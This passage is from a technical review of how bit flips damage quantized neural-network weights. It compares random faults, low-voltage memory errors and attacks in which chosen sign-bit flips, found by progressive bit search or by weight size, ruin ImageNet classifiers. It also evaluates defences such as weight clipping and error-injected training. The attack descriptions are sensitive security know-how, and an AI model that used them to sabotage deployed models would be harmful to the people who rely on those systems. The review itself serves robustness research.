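The int8 limit holds only if the scale is intact. Software often stores scales in floating point, and Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Arithmetic to Logic* that a bit flip in a shared scale multiplies the output of the whole layer. A random flip is unlikely to hit a scale. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, one 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point, it has about one chance in 200,000 of landing outside the weights. But an attacker who can choose the bit can target the scale directly, or the 32-bit biases, which also allow larger changes than the weights do.

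### The size of a random flip

Suppose that one bit of an int8 weight flips and that all eight are equally likely. The mean square of the change is

(1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 + 16,384) / 8 × s² = 21,845 / 8 × s² ≈ 2,731s²

The root mean square change from a random bit flip is about 52s, or 0.26 in the example layer. The sign bit contributes 16,384 of the 21,845 in the sum of squared changes, or three quarters. Bit 6 contributes most of the rest, and the six lower bits together contribute only 6%. Half of all random flips move the weight by no more than eight steps, so the root mean square overstates the typical change. Huang and colleagues express the same result for activations as the limit of the range divided by √6.

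Random flips also have a preferred direction. The eight changes in the table for code 40 add up to −81 steps, an average of about −10. For any code q the average is (−1 − 2q)/8, so random flips tend to lower positive weights and raise negative ones. When many weights are wrong, the scattered part of their errors partly cancels in a neuron's sum, but the average shift can accumulate. Bacellar and colleagues derived a formula that separates the two effects. If every bit flips independently with probability p, and y is the sum of codes times inputs, the expected squared error for int8 is

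p(1 − p) × 21,845 × Σx² + p² × (Σx(1 + 2q))²

The first term comes from the scatter and the second from the average shift. Because the second term can grow with the square of the number of inputs, Bacellar and colleagues warn that errors may affect wide layers disproportionately. In an 8-bit network, the second term is usually small. In one of ResNet-18's longest sums, with 4,608 inputs all equal to 1 and codes that average zero, it is 0.2% of the first term when one bit in 100 flips. It would be larger if the codes averaged well above or below zero. The formula also assumes that bits flip independently, so it does not describe the bursts of errors that Bacellar and colleagues note real hardware can produce.

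Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, found that flipping 1% of the bits in an 8-bit network produced errors larger than the weights. The signal-to-noise ratio was −0.65 decibels, so the errors' mean square was about 16% larger than the weights'. For ordinary rounding the ratio was 33.6 decibels, which puts the errors' mean square at less than a two-thousandth of the weights', so a network that tolerates rounding may not tolerate bit flips.

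### How scale, bit width and encoding matter

The change a bit flip makes to a weight is proportional to the scale s, which the largest weight determines. If a single outlier raises the maximum in the example layer from 0.635 to 2.54, s rises from 0.005 to 0.02 and every possible flip in the layer becomes four times as large. The weight of 0.20 then has the code 10, and a sign-bit flip turns it into −2.36, compared with −0.44 before. Giving each channel its own scale confines this effect to the outlier's channel. Developers can also choose a tighter range and clip the outlier. Huang and colleagues found that many different ranges left the accuracy of an undamaged network almost unchanged.

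Dividing all the weights by ten would not help. The error from each flip would be ten times smaller, but so would the correct weights, and Stutz and colleagues point out that a network's decision usually does not depend on the overall size of its weights. The ratio between the largest weight and the typical one matters more. If most weights are close to the maximum, the error is large only compared with the few smaller ones.

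Using fewer bits per weight leaves fewer bits that a fault can flip, but makes each quantization step larger. The following table assumes a largest weight of 0.635 throughout. The last column compares the expected squared error per weight when every stored bit is equally likely to flip.

| Bits per weight | Step | Change from a sign-bit flip | Root mean square of one random flip | Expected squared error (int8 = 1) |
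|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00002 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 1.28 |

A random bit flip does less damage on average in a 16-bit weight than in an 8-bit one, because more of the bits are unimportant. But a 16-bit weight also has twice as many bits to flip, and the two effects cancel. Huang and colleagues predicted this and confirmed it in simulations of ResNet-18 and the older classifier VGG-11. A 4-bit weight does slightly worse than either.

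This complicates the claim by Bacellar and colleagues that lower precision makes networks more resilient. Their formula for integers measures squared error in steps, and the result falls from 21,845 at 8 bits to 85 at 4 bits. However, if the weights have to cover the same range, each step becomes 18 times as large, and squaring that factor more than cancels the gain. Int8's advantage over float32 comes from having no exponent, and the calculation gives no reason to expect a further benefit from int4.

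Flipping bit k moves a weight by 2ᵏ steps whether its code is signed or unsigned. The 2017 scheme stored weights as integers from 0 to 255, and Jacob and colleagues converted them to signed codes by subtracting 128. In binary, this only inverts the top bit, so 168 (10101000) becomes 40 (00101000). With a zero-point of 128, flipping the top bit of the unsigned code 168 gives 40, which stands for 40 − 128 = −88, as in the signed version. Other zero-points can alter the direction of a change, but not its size.

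The range can matter more. If a layer's weights run from −0.2 to 0.635, an asymmetric range that fits them exactly has a step of about 0.0033, and the largest change from a single bit flip falls from 0.64 to 0.42. Stutz and colleagues nevertheless measured large differences in robustness between signed and unsigned codes in asymmetric ranges. The size of a single flip cannot explain these differences.

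### The forbidden code −128

Flipping the sign bit of code 0 gives 10000000, or −128, a value that Google's specification excludes from weights. In the example layer, this changes a weight of zero to −0.64, one step beyond the most negative weight the format allows. A single bit flip can also turn seven other codes into −128: −127, −126, −124, −120, −112, −96 and −64.

The processor can still multiply by −128, but the 16-bit additions in Jacob and colleagues' phone software rely on no weight being −128. A single tampered weight cannot make these additions overflow, because the largest product involving −128 is 16,384, the largest product with an ordinary weight is 16,256, and their sum of 32,640 still fits in a signed 16-bit integer.

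Two weights changed to −128 could overflow a signed 16-bit register if the software adds their products there and both inputs also have the code −128. The sum would be 32,768, one more than the register can hold, and ordinary integer addition would wrap it to −32,768. The resulting error of 65,536 corresponds to 6.55 in the example layer. Inputs of −128 can be common, because this is the code for zero when the zero-point is −128, and ReLU produces many zeros. This is the only case in which a few flipped weight bits can cause a larger error than the weight changes would cause separately. A routine that adds each product directly to a 32-bit accumulator would avoid this overflow.

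Correct conversion software never writes −128, so a weight array that contains it has been changed. Checking for −128 would catch only a small share of bit flips, because most flips produce another permitted code.

### From one weight to a neuron's output

A neuron multiplies each weight by an input x, so one flip changes its total by

Δy = ±2ᵏ × s × x

The earlier example layer had weights of 0.5 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.1. Flipping the sign bit of the second weight turns its code from −50 to 78 and the weight from −0.25 to 0.39. Flipping the sign bit of the first turns 0.5 into −0.14. The result depends on the inputs:

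| Weight with flipped sign bit | Inputs | Total before | Total after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 2.27 | 0.35 | 2.27 |
| First | 2 and 3 | 0.35 | −0.93 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Second | 2 and 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Second | 2 and 5 | −0.15 | 3.05 | 0 | 2.55 |

In the first row, the whole error of 1.92 reaches the next layer. In the second, ReLU replaces the negative total with zero, so the output falls by only 0.35 even though the total falls by 1.28. In the third, the input is zero, so the altered weight has no effect on the output. In the last row, the 8-bit output format clips the result at 2.55. Bacellar and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in general terms, saying that ReLU passes on large upward errors in full but limits downward ones to the size of the correct output.

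The third row does not hold if integer software computed its zero-point correction before the bit flipped, because the stored correction no longer matches the weights. An input of zero has the code −128, so a change of 128 in the weight code changes the uncorrected sum by −16,384, or −1.64 as a real number. The total then falls from 1.1 to −0.54, and the output becomes 0. The formula with x therefore applies to networks that convert their weights back to real numbers, and to integer networks that compute the correction after the tampering. With an outdated correction, the input's code times its scale replaces x in the formula.

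### From one neuron to the label

An altered weight in a convolutional layer affects only one output channel. A late layer of ResNet-18 has 512 channels, so the other 511 are still correct. The next layer combines all 512, so the error spreads to every channel.

Whether the error grows in later layers depends on their weights. Bacellar and colleagues use a simple model in which each layer multiplies an error by the same factor. After 17 layers, a factor of 0.9 reduces the error to about 17% of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it five times as large. Huang and colleagues compare the error with the normal variation of the activations. They predict that this ratio stays roughly constant from layer to layer, because weights that amplify random errors amplify the correct values equally. Their simulations of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 mostly agreed with this prediction. The two results are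 compatible because the first concerns absolute error and the second concerns relative error. Both describe averages, but an attacker looks for bit flips whose errors later layers amplify unusually strongly.

The label changes only if the error gives another label the highest score. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a tiny 4-bit network, in which the first of two labels wins with a score of 0 against −0.14. A weight in the last layer has the code −1, and flipping one of its four bits turns it into −2, −3, −5 or 7. The first three values lower the losing score, so the label stays the same. The sign-bit flip, which produces 7, raises that score to 1 and changes the label.

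Huang and colleagues also estimated how random disturbance affects the accuracy of a two-label classifier. If the intact network is always right, their formula gives an accuracy of 99.8% when the disturbance is half as large as the normal variation of the scores, and 92% when the two are equal. A classifier with 1,000 labels is more fragile because any of 999 wrong scores may exceed the right one.

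A limit on each weight's change doesn't yield a useful limit on the change in the network's output, because a strict limit has to allow for errors that all push in the most harmful direction. If the inputs to a sum of 4,608 products are each wrong by 0.01 and every weight could be as large as 0.635, the total could be wrong by 29. A second such layer could turn errors of 29 into errors of about 86,000. Most real weights are much smaller, and their signs are mixed, but even a limit calculated from the actual weights quickly becomes pessimistic over many layers. Clipping the activations to 8 bits keeps every score within its 256 codes, but any label could still have the highest score within that range.

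The size of the changes also predicts the damage poorly. The 13 chosen flips with which Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18 to guessing moved its codes by at most 13 × 128 = 1,664 steps in total. 100 random flips barely affected the same network, even though a random flip moves a code by about 32 steps on average, for a total of roughly 3,190. Steps differ in size between layers, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the location of the flips clearly mattered far more than their number or combined size.

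## Experiments with random bit errors

The simplest way to measure the damage from bit flips is to flip randomly chosen bits in a working network and test its accuracy. Such experiments simulate accidental faults, or an attacker who can cause faults but cannot choose which bits they affect.

### One flip at a time

Hong and colleagues flipped single bits in 19 floating-point networks and measured the accuracy after each flip. They tested every bit of every parameter in eight small networks for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A full test of VGG16 on ImageNet would have taken about 942 days, so for the five ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

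Between 40% and 99% of each network's parameters were vulnerable, meaning that flipping at least one of a parameter's bits removed more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. The share for ResNet-50 was 47.8%. In the five small networks for which Hong and colleagues counted the directions, only changes from 0 to 1 did this much damage, which fits the explanation that huge weights cause the harm. ReLU explains why the share is usually close to half. A huge negative weight tends to produce a negative total, which ReLU replaces with zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one MNIST network with PReLU, which scales negative totals and passes them on, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

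These percentages count parameters with at least one dangerous bit. Usually only one of a parameter's 32 bits is dangerous, so a random flip in ResNet-50 has about a 1.5% chance of doing this much harm. An attacker can overcome these low odds by trying repeatedly. Hong and colleagues simulated a Rowhammer attacker who cannot choose which bits to flip, using a database of the bits that flip in 12 different memory set-ups. They made 25 runs per set-up against floating-point VGG16, with up to 300 attempts in each run. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs removed more than a tenth of the accuracy. For the most fault-prone memory, 24 runs did so, and for another, only one did. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program.

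Hong and colleagues also tested an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. They tested every one of its roughly 500,000 bits, and no single flip reduced the accuracy from 99.03% to below about 89%. None of its 62,600 parameters was therefore vulnerable, compared with 30,686 of 62,598 in the floating-point version. Their introduction mentions that 1–2% of parameters are vulnerable in low-precision networks, but they measured 0% for the 8-bit network and 1% for one whose weights are almost all −1 or 1.

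This is a complete result for one small network on an easy task, but Hong and colleagues did not repeat the experiment for 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They also doubted that quantization was a practical remedy, because retraining a large network can take a week on a supercomputer, but post-training quantization avoids this problem because it requires no retraining.

### A hundred flips in ResNet-18

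Rakin and colleagues flipped random bits in ResNet-18, a much larger 8-bit network. After 100 flips, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen by only about 0.6 percentage points, whereas a single flip could ruin the floating-point version.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Rakin and colleagues always put the single flip in the top exponent bit. A fairer test would make 100 random flips in the floating-point network too. If ResNet-18 is about as vulnerable as the ResNet-50 that Hong and colleagues tested, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of those flips would remove more than a tenth of its accuracy. Int8 therefore keeps a large advantage even when the floating-point flips are random.

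On average, 12 or 13 of 100 random flips in an 8-bit network land on sign bits. Even a dozen very large changes to arbitrary weights therefore do little harm, although the searched attack on the same network needed only about that many flips in total. However, 100 flips affect only about one bit in a million, and the experiment does not show how many random flips the network could tolerate.

### Memory at low voltage

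Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, tested far higher error rates, from one bit in 10,000 to one in 40 on CIFAR-10 and up to one in five on MNIST. They wanted to save energy in chips designed to run neural networks, which keep weights in SRAM. Lowering the memory's voltage reduces its power use with the square of the voltage. But below a certain voltage some memory cells start to fail, and the number of failures grows exponentially as the voltage drops further. A network that tolerated errors in 1% of its bits would let the memory use roughly 30% less energy. An attacker who gained control of the voltage could cause the same faults on purpose.

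Stutz and colleagues' error model has one main parameter, the bit error rate p. For each bit of each weight, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flips the bit if the number is no larger than p. Every bit is equally likely to flip, whether it is a 0 or a 1. The random numbers stay fixed for each simulated chip, so every bit that is wrong at a rate of 0.5% is also wrong at 1%, just as bits that fail at one voltage on a real chip also fail at lower voltages. They simulated 50 chips and reported the average test error, the percentage of test images that the network mislabels.

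Most of the experiments used SimpleNet, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits at 8 bits per weight. With an ordinary symmetric quantizer, its test error was 4.36% without bit errors and 4.82% at a bit error rate of 0.01% (about 4,400 flipped bits). It rose to 24.76% at a rate of 0.5% and 72.65% at 1%, approaching the 90% expected from random guessing.

### Small choices in the quantizer

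Stutz and colleagues found that quantizer details with almost no effect on normal accuracy could determine whether a network remained accurate despite bit errors. The table gives SimpleNet's test error in percent at several bit error rates. Each row after the second adds one change to the quantizer.

| Quantizer | No errors | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symmetric range for the whole network | 4.63 | 86.01 | 90.71 | 90.57 |
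| One symmetric range per layer | 4.36 | 5.51 | 24.76 | 72.65 |
| Asymmetric ranges | 4.36 | 6.47 | 40.78 | 76.72 |
| Unsigned codes | 4.42 | 6.97 | 17.00 | 54.57 |
| Rounding instead of truncation | 4.32 | 5.10 | 11.28 | 32.05 |

When all layers share a single quantization range, the largest weight in the network determines how much a bit flip changes every other weight. At a bit error rate of 0.05%, a network quantized this way did little better than guessing, while one with a separate range for each layer was hardly affected.

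Asymmetric ranges made the network less robust until Stutz and colleagues switched to unsigned codes, even though the smaller steps in these ranges should have helped. They believe the sign bit is the cause, because it no longer matches the sign of the weight in an asymmetric range. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 then raises the weight, unless it is the sign bit, in which case the weight falls. But this effect also occurs with signed codes in a symmetric range, so the explanation is not fully convincing. Each row also describes a separately trained network, so part of the difference may come from training.

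The last change replaces truncation, which drops the fraction, with rounding to the nearest integer. In a test at a bit error rate of 2.5%, rounding reduced the average error in the weights by only 2%, but at a rate of 1% it cut the test error from 54.57% to 32.05%. The effect was even larger for 4-bit networks. At a rate of 0.05%, the test error was 90.40% with truncation and 5.75% with rounding, although the two networks were almost equally accurate without bit errors. The network had apparently learned to compensate for truncation during training, but this stopped working once bits flipped.

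Standard conversion programs already round. Stutz and colleagues also tested their improved quantizer with symmetric ranges, which are closer to the format Google specifies. With these ranges, the test error was 17.11% at a bit error rate of 0.5% and 55.35% at 1%, so the best row of the table somewhat understates the error of an ordinary int8 network.

### Limiting the weights

Weight clipping, which limits the size of weights during training, brought a further improvement. Whenever an update pushes a weight beyond the limit, the training program moves it back. The table shows test error in percent for SimpleNet with the improved quantizer. The last row adds a second method, injecting bit errors during training.

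| Training method | No errors | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.32 | 5.54 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 89.01 |
| Limit 0.15 | 4.42 | 5.31 | 7.81 | 13.08 | 61.20 |
| Limit 0.1 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 27.02 |
| Limit 0.05 | 5.44 | 5.90 | 6.53 | 7.18 | 9.56 |
| Limit 0.05 and injected errors | 5.42 | 5.78 | 6.26 | 6.71 | 8.02 |

A smaller range also means a smaller scale, but shrinking all the weights does not by itself make a network more robust. Stutz and colleagues confirmed this with networks whose normalization makes the output independent of the overall size of the weights. They took a network trained without a limit on its weights and scaled the weights down to the range of a clipped network. At a bit error rate of 1%, its test error was 35.25% before scaling and 35.28% afterwards, compared with 16.09% for the clipped network.

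Clipping works because it makes the network spread its computation over many weights. Training pushes a network towards confident predictions, which require large differences between the scores of the labels. If no weight can be large, the network can reach such differences only by using many weights of moderate size. Suppose that ten inputs all equal 1 and that their weighted sum should also be 1. One network has a single weight of 1 and nine of 0, and another has ten weights of 0.1. Flipping a sign bit changes a weight by about the size of the largest weight in the layer, so a flip in any of the ten weights shifts the sum by about 1 in the first network and about 0.1 in the second.

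The trained networks fit this account, since the clipped ones had fewer weights at zero and more near the maximum. Stutz and colleagues also tested it by reducing the pressure for confidence with label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. At a bit error rate of 1%, this raised the test error from 13.08% to 29.40% with a limit of 0.15, but only from 7.18% to 7.30% with a limit of 0.05. The pressure for confidence therefore seems to matter less when the limit is tight.

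Clipping the weights to a limit of 0.05 raised the test error without bit errors by about one percentage point, and a limit of 0.025 raised it to 7.10%, because the network could no longer make confident predictions. Clipping also worked for networks that Stutz and colleagues quantized only after training. With a limit of 0.1 and a bit error rate of 1%, such a network had a test error of 9.80%, compared with 30.58% without clipping. A developer can therefore use clipping with post-training quantization, but has to apply it while training the original network.

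### Training with injected errors

Random bit error training exposes the network to faults before deployment. Each training step computes gradients once with the correct quantized weights and once with a copy in which random bits have been flipped, then uses both to update the floating-point weights. The flips begin only after the network has learned the task reasonably well, because starting earlier can prevent it from learning at all. Training took Stutz and colleagues about three times as long as usual, which they attribute partly to unoptimized code, but the finished network runs at its usual speed.

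The benefit of training with injected bit errors depends on the bit error rate at test time. With a weight limit of 0.1, training with 1% errors reduced the test error from 12.22% to 8.65% at a bit error rate of 1.5%, but made no difference at 2.5%. In most of these results, clipping the weights provides more of the protection than injecting errors does. With a limit of 0.05, injected errors lowered the test error only from 7.18% to 6.71% at a bit error rate of 1%.

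The program has to draw new bit flips at every step because a network trained on one fixed pattern can adapt to that pattern. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on a single pattern with 2.5% bit errors, and its test error on that pattern was 7.87%. When they removed some of the bit errors to reduce the rate to 1%, the test error rose to 14.14%. Earlier researchers had trained networks on the measured faults of a particular chip, and this result suggests that such a network could fail if someone raised the voltage, which reduces the number of faults.

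In the 2021 extension of this work, Stutz and colleagues set separate weight limits for each layer. They estimate that an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network could then use about 20% less energy while losing less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

### Other networks and measured faults

Stutz and colleagues built SimpleNet with group normalization instead of the batch normalization used in a standard ResNet. Group normalization computes averages from the current image instead of using stored ones. At a bit error rate of 0.5% and with no weight limit, SimpleNet's test error was 52.52% with batch normalization and 11.28% with group normalization. They suspected that the stored averages no longer matched the activations of a damaged network. When they computed new averages from the test images, the error fell to 9.63%, which supports this explanation. Developers usually fold batch normalization into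 the weights before deployment, but Stutz and colleagues did not, so the 52.52% figure may not apply to a deployed network.

ResNet-50 was less robust than SimpleNet, even with group normalization. On CIFAR-10, its test error was 6.81% without bit errors and 32.94% at a bit error rate of 0.5%. A weight limit of 0.1 reduced the test error at that rate to 9.27%, and adding training with injected bit errors reduced it to 7.87%. Networks also tolerated fewer bit errors on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a bit error rate of 0.1% raised the test error by more than three percentage points despite both protections. Stutz and colleagues did not test ImageNet, so a tolerance of 1% on CIFAR-10 does not show what rate an ImageNet classifier can tolerate.

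They did, however, test SimpleNet with fault patterns measured on three real chips. On the first, the faults were scattered much as in the random model. Without a weight limit, the test error was 23.57% at a fault rate of about 0.86%, in line with the simulations. On the other two chips, faults clustered along memory columns and mostly changed 0s to 1s. The third chip's faults produced a test error of 80.49% at a rate of only about 0.5%, compared with 11.28% under the random model. Faults along a column may hit the same bit position in many weights, including the sign bit. The random model can therefore greatly underestimate the damage from real faults. With a weight limit of 0.05 and injected errors, the test error under the third chip's faults was 12.44%.

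### A million error patterns

To check whether 50 simulated chips were enough, Stutz and colleagues repeated one test with a million random error patterns at a bit error rate of 1%. The average test error without a weight limit was 31.97%, almost the same as the original 32.05%. The standard deviation was about six percentage points, so some chips would do considerably worse than the average. The researchers also proved that, with a million patterns and 10,000 test images, the true average exceeds the measured one by at most 4.1 percentage points, with a probability of 99%.

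This is strong evidence about the average damage, which is the right measure for scattered accidental faults or for an attacker who cannot choose which bits to flip. With the ordinary quantizer, such an attacker would have to corrupt about 220,000 of SimpleNet's bits to raise its test error to 25%. The bound does not limit the damage from any particular pattern. At a rate of 1%, a given set of 13 bits flips together in one pattern out of 10²⁶, so a million random patterns would almost certainly not include it. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such a set directly.

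## Experiments with bits chosen by an attacker

An 8-bit ResNet-18 has about 93.5 million weight bits, from which an attacker could choose roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ pairs or 10⁹⁴ sets of 13. The experiments with random flips suggest that almost all of these sets are harmless, and no computer could test them all. The attacker therefore needs to find a harmful set by testing only a tiny fraction of them.

### Searching one bit at a time

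Rakin and colleagues tried to make the network's loss as large as possible with a limited number of bit flips. The loss, which training lowers, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The attacker does not need correct labels, because the intact network's outputs can serve as the desired ones. For ImageNet, a random sample of 256 images was enough for the attack.

Their method, progressive bit search, picks one bit per round. It starts from the gradient g of the loss for each weight, which gives an estimate of the effect of changing that weight by Δw:

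ΔL ≈ g × Δw

Flipping bit k changes a weight by 2ᵏ steps, so the sign bit has the largest estimated effect of the eight. The weight of 0.20 in the earlier example has the code 40 and a scale of 0.005. If its gradient is −1, lowering the weight raises the loss. Flipping the sign bit lowers the weight by 0.64 and should raise the loss by about the same amount. Flipping bit 5 should raise the loss by about 0.16, and flipping bit 3 by about 0.04. The other five flips would raise the weight and lower the loss. If the gradient were +1, flipping the sign bit would lower the loss, and the most harmful choice would be bit 6, with an estimated effect of 0.32.

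These estimates are accurate only for small changes, and flipping a sign bit makes a large one, so the search uses them only to choose a candidate bit in each layer. It flips each candidate in turn, measures the actual loss and restores the bit. It then permanently flips the candidate that raised the loss most and starts the next round from the damaged network. ResNet-18 has 21 arrays of convolutional and final-layer weights, so 13 rounds require only 273 trial flips.

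The search evaluates only the next flip at each step, so it can miss a smaller set of bits that do harm only when flipped together. The number of flips it finds is therefore an upper limit on the number an attacker needs. A network that withstands the 12 flips this search chooses might still fail after 12 others.

Quantization does not prevent an attacker from using gradients. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which complicates training, but the weights of a finished network are already rounded, so Rakin and colleagues could calculate gradients for the stored values directly.

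### A dozen flips on ImageNet

The table shows how many bit flips reduced each of four 8-bit ImageNet classifiers to an accuracy below 0.2%, twice that of random guessing. Each figure is the median of five trials with different random samples of images.

| Network | Weight bits (millions) | Accuracy before, % | Flips, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 | 56.13 | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 | 69.50 | 13 |
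| ResNet-34 | 174 | 73.13 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 | 75.84 | 11 |

In ResNet-50, 11 flips change about one bit in 19 million. Rakin and colleagues infer from the three ResNets that larger ones need fewer flips, but the medians differ by only two flips and come from five trials each. In their own 8-bit results on CIFAR-10, the larger network needed more flips. The median was 10 for ResNet-20 and 18 for ResNet-56, which has almost three times as many layers.

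The number of sample pictures mattered little. Rakin and colleagues repeated the attack on ResNet-18 with samples of 16 to 256 pictures. The attack was strongest with 128 and slightly weaker with 16, but 32 pictures worked better than 64 or 256. The researchers suggest that a small sample represents the test images poorly and that a large one makes it hard to raise the loss on every picture. The irregular pattern could equally be due to chance. Either way, an attacker does not need a large collection of pictures.

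The attack reduces accuracy only to the level of random guessing, whereas adversarial examples can reduce it to zero. Rakin and colleagues explain that adversarial noise is designed for each picture separately, while all pictures pass through the same altered weights.

### No clear protection from the number of bits

Rakin and colleagues also compared 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit weights in four CIFAR-10 networks they had retrained after quantization. They counted an attack as successful once accuracy fell below 11%. The table shows the median number of flips in five trials, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

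| Network | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
| ResNet-32 | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
| ResNet-44 | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
| ResNet-56 | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

Twenty flips or fewer were enough to ruin the network in 49 of the 60 trials. The 4-bit version of ResNet-20 was the easiest to ruin, but the 4-bit versions of the other three networks had the highest median flip counts or tied for them. Most differences between bit widths are smaller than the spread among trials of a single version, so five trials per version are too few to show whether bit width has an effect.

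There is no arithmetic reason to expect 4-bit weights to resist these attacks much better than 8-bit weights, since flipping the sign bit changes a weight by nearly as much at 8 bits as at 4. An attacker who can always choose the sign bit gains nothing from the less significant bits that 4-bit quantization removes.

The table also shows how much the count depends on the sample of pictures. The same 8-bit ResNet-44 failed after six flips in one trial and after 22 in another. It therefore takes many trials to show that one network or defence requires a few more flips than another.

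### Why so few flips are enough

Rakin and colleagues suggest that errors introduced early in a network grow as they pass through later layers. They tested this on VGG16 with CIFAR-10 by restricting the attack to a single layer. Twenty flips in the first layer lowered accuracy to 10.06%, but 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. When the attack could use every layer, it needed 15 flips to lower accuracy to 10%, and nine of them were in the first six layers.

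This experiment shows that early layers are a better target in VGG16, but it does not show that errors grow as they pass through later layers. A weight in the first layer applies at every position in the image and contributes to everything computed afterwards, while a weight in the last layer affects the score of only one label. Bit flips in the first layer could therefore do more damage even if later layers passed on errors without enlarging them.

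The explanation fits ResNets less well. Rakin and colleagues report that the chosen bits tend to be spread evenly across the layers, and they concede that their account may be too simple for other architectures. ResNet-56 also needed more flips than ResNet-20 at all three bit widths, although the deeper network should be easier to ruin if the main cause is errors growing through many layers. Shortcut connections may explain this, because they carry a correct copy of earlier results past a damaged layer.

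*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* gives further evidence that early layers are important, though it probably concerns floating-point networks. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier, flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers removed 93.9% of the network's accuracy, while the same change in the last ten layers removed 0.01%. Flips in the very first layer were less effective. One flip there removed 59.5%, and two removed 53.7%, so the second flip partly repaired the damage.

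The researchers saw similar repairs when two flips fell in the same kernel, one of the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides over an image. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips in different kernels removed 81% of the accuracy. A third flip in one of those kernels reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while a third flip in an undamaged kernel increased it to 94%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and many early kernels detect edges by subtracting one side from the other. Two sign changes in such a kernel can therefore produce errors that mostly cancel.

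An attacker therefore needs flips whose errors add up. This helps explain why a dozen chosen sign bits can ruin ResNet-18 while a hundred random flips, which include about a dozen sign bits, do not.

### Which bits the attacks choose

In preparation for its defence, *DeepNcode* counted the bits chosen by three published attacks, namely progressive bit search and two attacks that aim at particular misclassifications. In 3,700 runs on 8-bit networks, the attacks changed 158,310 weights and flipped the sign bit in 80.4% of them. If the attacks had picked one bit per weight at random, the figure would be 12.5%.

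This preference for sign bits is expected from the calculation behind progressive bit search, because the estimated effect of flipping a sign bit is twice that of flipping bit 6 and at least four times that of flipping any lower bit in the same weight. The preference is not absolute, because flipping the sign bit moves roughly half of the weights in the direction that helps the network, and flipping another bit in those weights may still harm it. Attacks that try to preserve normal accuracy may also need smaller, more precise changes.

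Most of the altered 8-bit weights had only one or two flipped bits, and none had more than four. The researchers also ran 3,800 attacks on 4-bit networks, where the sign bit flipped in 71.4% of the changed weights, compared with 25% for random choices. Relative to chance, this preference for the sign bit was weaker than in 8-bit networks, as expected when weights have fewer unimportant bits to avoid.

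These percentages give the most weight to the attacks that needed the most flips. The 8-bit attacks changed 43 weights on average, far more than progressive bit search needs to ruin a ResNet. The percentages also cover only ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Favoring sign bits narrows the search, but the attacker still has to choose which of ResNet-18's 11.7 million weights to change.

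### Choosing weights by size alone

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* presents a much simpler way to choose which bits to flip. Its basic attack reverses the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, changing at most one weight per kernel. This requires no images, gradients or trial runs. A second version improves the ranking of weights by using gradients from one forward and one backward pass with a random input.

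The researchers measured how much of its original accuracy each of 48 ImageNet classifiers lost. With ten flips, both versions of the attack removed more than 60% of that accuracy in most of the networks. Random flips did far less damage. Even 100,000 random sign changes had no consistent effect on many networks, although 16 of the 48 lost at least half of their accuracy.

Results vary widely between networks. Ten flips removed 99.9% of MobileNetV2's accuracy, but only 70.6% of ResNet-18's and 32.4% of ResNet-152's. The headline result, a loss of 99.8% in ResNet-50 after two flips, comes from the version that includes a pass with a random input. Without that pass, the first two flips removed 6.6%. For eight flips without the pass, the paper reports a loss of 99.7% in one table and 40.8% in another, so its ResNet-50 figures should be read with some caution.

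The paper is also unclear about the number format. It defines the attack for 32-bit floating point, where reversing a sign takes one flip. It labels its main comparison with earlier attacks "INT8", but an appendix repeats the figures and describes the networks as full precision, which fits the rest of the paper better. These results are therefore weak evidence about int8 networks, and the arithmetic is another reason not to apply them there.

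In floating point, flipping the sign bit turns a weight w into −w, a change of 2|w|. The researchers justify their preference for large weights with a standard approximation for the increase in loss:

ΔL ≈ ½ × H × (Δw)² = 2Hw²

H measures how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes. If H is similar throughout a layer, the largest weight is the best target. In int8, however, a sign-bit flip changes every weight in a layer with one scale by the same 128s, and the formula becomes

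ΔL ≈ ½ × H × (128s)² = 8,192Hs²

The weight's size drops out, leaving only the layer's scale and H. Weight size can therefore help identify a promising layer but not a particular weight in it, unless large weights also happen to have a large H. Flipping the sign bit of the largest code, 127, changes it to −1, which brings the weight close to zero instead of negating it.

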